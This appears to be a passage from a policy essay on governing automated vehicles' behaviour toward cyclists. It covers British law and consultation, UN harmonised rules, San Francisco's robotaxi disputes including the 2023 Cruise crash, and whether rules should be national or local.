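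A separate part of the test probably settles this case. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires a vehicle to be able to travel legally as well as safely, and "legally" means with an "acceptably low" risk of committing a traffic infraction. A vehicle that crossed the line behind every cyclist riding at 12 mph would presumably fail. One that crossed only after ten minutes behind a cyclist, or only once in a thousand journeys, is harder to judge because the act doesn't specify a number for "acceptably low".

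The legality test helps much less once a vehicle can no longer wait. For example, if a broken line turns solid while a robotaxi is beside a cyclist, one manufacturer could cite principle 1 for programming its vehicles to move back in, close to the cyclist, while another could cite principle 7 for programming them to stay out. Both might obtain authorisation, and cyclists could not tell which kind of vehicle was beside them.

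The government could prevent this by adding one sentence, for instance that once a vehicle has begun to pass a cyclist, keeping the gap takes priority over following the road markings. It would only have to decide which principle takes priority in the few pairs that conflict in traffic, rather than rank all ten. The search for conflicts that Rakow and colleagues propose is one way to find those pairs.

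The consultation wasn't designed to produce such decisions. In about 35 questions, respondents can say whether they agree with each principle, suggest changes to its wording and propose additions, but they aren't asked which principle should give way when two conflict. Someone who wants vehicles to obey the law and be considerate to cyclists can tick "agree" for both. If 90% of respondents did so, the government would know that both principles were popular, but not what the public wants a vehicle to do when it can't satisfy both.

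### The United Nations rules

Manufacturers sell the same vehicle in many countries, so governments also agree on common rules through the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe. The forum adopted rules on automated driving in June 2026. Members of its 1958 agreement include Britain and countries outside Europe, such as Japan and Australia, and the EU votes on behalf of its member states. Adopting a regulation under that agreement requires four-fifths of the votes cast. A government can decline to apply a regulation, but if it does apply it, it must generally accept vehicles that another member has approved under it.

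The United States and China don't belong to the 1958 agreement but take part in a parallel one from 1998. Its members adopt global technical regulations by consensus and then decide domestically what to do with them. Industry associations and other organisations can contribute to the technical work under either agreement, but only governments can vote, which excludes cities and individual road users such as cyclists.

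The British consultation paper describes the regulation as it stood just before the vote. A manufacturer must operate a safety management system, monitor its vehicles in service, have its test methods evaluated, and make a structured case, supported by evidence, that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The paper gives early 2027 as the expected date for the rules to come into force.

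These requirements make it harder to sell a dangerous vehicle, but they don't rank a cyclist's comfort against obeying a solid line or saving a passenger's time. What counts as "unreasonable" is a value judgment, which the regulation mostly leaves to the authority that examines the manufacturer's case. One authority could accept a vehicle that passes one metre from cyclists because it almost never hits them, while another could find the same record inadequate because that margin is safe only if the cyclist never wobbles.

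International rules can also limit what a country chooses for itself, because a minimum negotiated for all countries can easily become the standard each one adopts. The UN standard is a minimum, and the words "at least" let a country demand more. But the British government gave alignment with the UN standard as a reason not to demand more, since a higher British standard would add requirements for developers.

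### States and cities in the United States

In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, while the states license drivers, write traffic law and decide whether robotaxis may operate. Cities have only the powers that their state gives them. A 2017 Texas law, for example, bars cities from regulating automated vehicles. In California, the state Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the vehicles may drive, and the state Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers for money.

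That left cities with little power, as San Francisco found in 2023, when Cruise and Waymo applied to charge for rides at any hour throughout the city. City transport officials asked the California Public Utilities Commission to proceed more slowly, because robotaxis had been stopping unexpectedly and blocking traffic. The fire department reported more than 50 incidents in which robotaxis had interfered with its crews. After hours of public comment, the commission approved both applications on 10 August by three votes to one. John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer who voted in favour, acknowledged that the commission didn't yet have the data to compare the vehicles with human drivers.

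On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Pulling over was a fallback to clear the road, which is usually a good priority after a collision but was a terrible one with a person under the car. Later that month, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it believed the company had withheld video of the crash.

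The dispute shows that the officials who dealt with the vehicles every day could only make requests. The crash doesn't by itself prove San Francisco right, because the city had complained mainly about blocked streets and fire engines, not about this kind of crash, and Waymo's service carried on. The residents who complained that nobody had consulted them were partly mistaken, because the state commission had heard from many people. Their stronger complaint was that the city government, which they could vote out, had no power over the decision.

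A California bill to give cities more control failed in 2024. A law passed the same year lets the police, from July 2026, send a company a notice when one of its vehicles breaks a traffic law. A San Francisco officer who sees a robotaxi cut in on a cyclist can then report it, but the city still can't specify how much room robotaxis must leave. Building separate cycle tracks remains the most effective way for many cities to influence how these vehicles behave around cyclists.

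### One rule or many

Companies mostly want uniform rules. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, calls for operating approvals that apply throughout the EU. It also objects that extending an operating area by a few streets can amount to a new approval, with every document revised, even when the vehicle hasn't changed. The Lobbyregister's *Unterstützung autonome Fahrzeuge in Deutschland zuzulassen* (2025), an entry in parliament's public lobbying register, records that Volkswagen's software company CARIAD wants a single rule for all the German states. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, studies and companies see the lack of internationally harmonised rules as the biggest obstacle to selling these vehicles widely.

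They also have non-commercial arguments against letting each town set its own rules. A cyclist who rides through three towns on her way to work can't be expected to remember a different passing distance for each. Some towns would make bad rules, perhaps because most of their voters drive. Every variation also needs testing, and an untested combination of rules may fail in traffic.

The case for local variation is that towns differ in relevant ways. A passing gap that works on a wide suburban road may be impossible in a medieval centre, where the vehicle would end up following every bicycle across town. Residents also know things that a national ministry doesn't, and they live with the result. If San Francisco had been able to attach conditions to the permits, it could have dealt with the fire department's complaints before the expansion instead of after it.

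Each side's argument is stronger for some priorities than for others. The strongest reasons for uniformity apply to the protection of people outside the vehicle, who need to know what to expect and can't opt out. The reasons for local choice are stronger for how long a vehicle should wait, when it should pull in to let a queue pass, and whether it should take another route. National law could therefore fix the minimum gap and leave those matters to towns. Towns could fill in what the national ranking left open without overturning it, as with the partial rulebooks of Censi and colleagues.

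Towns needn't each run their own tests either. An approval authority could test a vehicle across a range of settings, such as gaps from 1.5 to 2.5 metres, and let each town choose a figure within that range. The tests would have to include the largest gap as well as the smallest, because the largest puts the vehicle farthest into the oncoming lane. Crossing a town boundary would then be much like entering a new speed limit zone, which vehicles already have to handle.

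### Experts, the public and organised interests

Germany relied on experts, which had some clear merits. The commission's ban on distinguishing by age came a year before the Moral Machine published millions of answers that favoured the young. A government that followed those answers would have had to explain to older people why vehicles should value them less. Constitutional lawyers are good at protecting people against popular preferences, which may be why the ban was written into the statute unchanged.

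Expertise did less to help the commission see the problem from a cyclist's point of view. The commission did ask for defensive driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, who include cyclists. But most of its famous rules concern collisions, and a member who had commuted by bicycle for years might have asked how vehicles should behave when no collision is going to happen. The car industry, by contrast, had two seats on the commission and one of the expert witnesses.

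Open consultations have a similar weakness, even though anyone may reply. A manufacturer has a lot to gain from answering 35 questions about a safety statement, and it can pay somebody to do it. A cyclist who is nervous about close passes could spend an evening answering them, but this would make almost no difference to how vehicles pass her. The economist Mancur Olson described this collective action problem in 1965, arguing that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake.

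There are signs of this in both countries. In Germany, the car industry association VDA commented on drafts of the act and its detailed ordinance in *Stellungnahme Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren* (2021), which opens by thanking the government for the chance to comment. In Britain, the government chose the safety standard that industry had defended as realistic, although some respondents wanted a higher one and a study by the consultancy DG Cities suggested that a higher one could significantly increase public support.

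None of this proves that industry won because it was organised. It may have been right that nobody can yet measure a higher standard, and a government that ignored the only people who had built the vehicles would write poor rules. Being organised doesn't guarantee success either. Consumers are also organised, though their groups represent passengers more than cyclists outside the vehicle. The German consumer federation vzbv told the Bundestag that the 2021 bill would overburden private owners by making them liable for both the driving system and its technical supervision, but the act still gives duties to a vehicle's keeper.

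Transparency makes the imbalance easier to detect. The British summary of the 2025 evidence, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026), breaks down the respondents by stakeholder group, and Germany's lobbying register lets anyone look up what CARIAD asked for. These records help readers discount a result that came mostly from one side, but they don't supply the missing views.

A government can pay to gather those views, as Britain did when it recruited drivers and non-drivers for its workshops. Britain could ask similar people about the pairs of principles that conflict, show them the case of the vehicle beside the cyclist as the line turns solid, and publish their answer next to industry's. Making this routine would take only modest changes to the British act. Parliament could split "road users" into motorists, cyclists and pedestrians, and require the minister to consult a panel chosen by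 lottery whenever the statement changes. Ministers could still reject the panel's recommendations, but they would have to do so before the 40 days ran out, while either House could still object.
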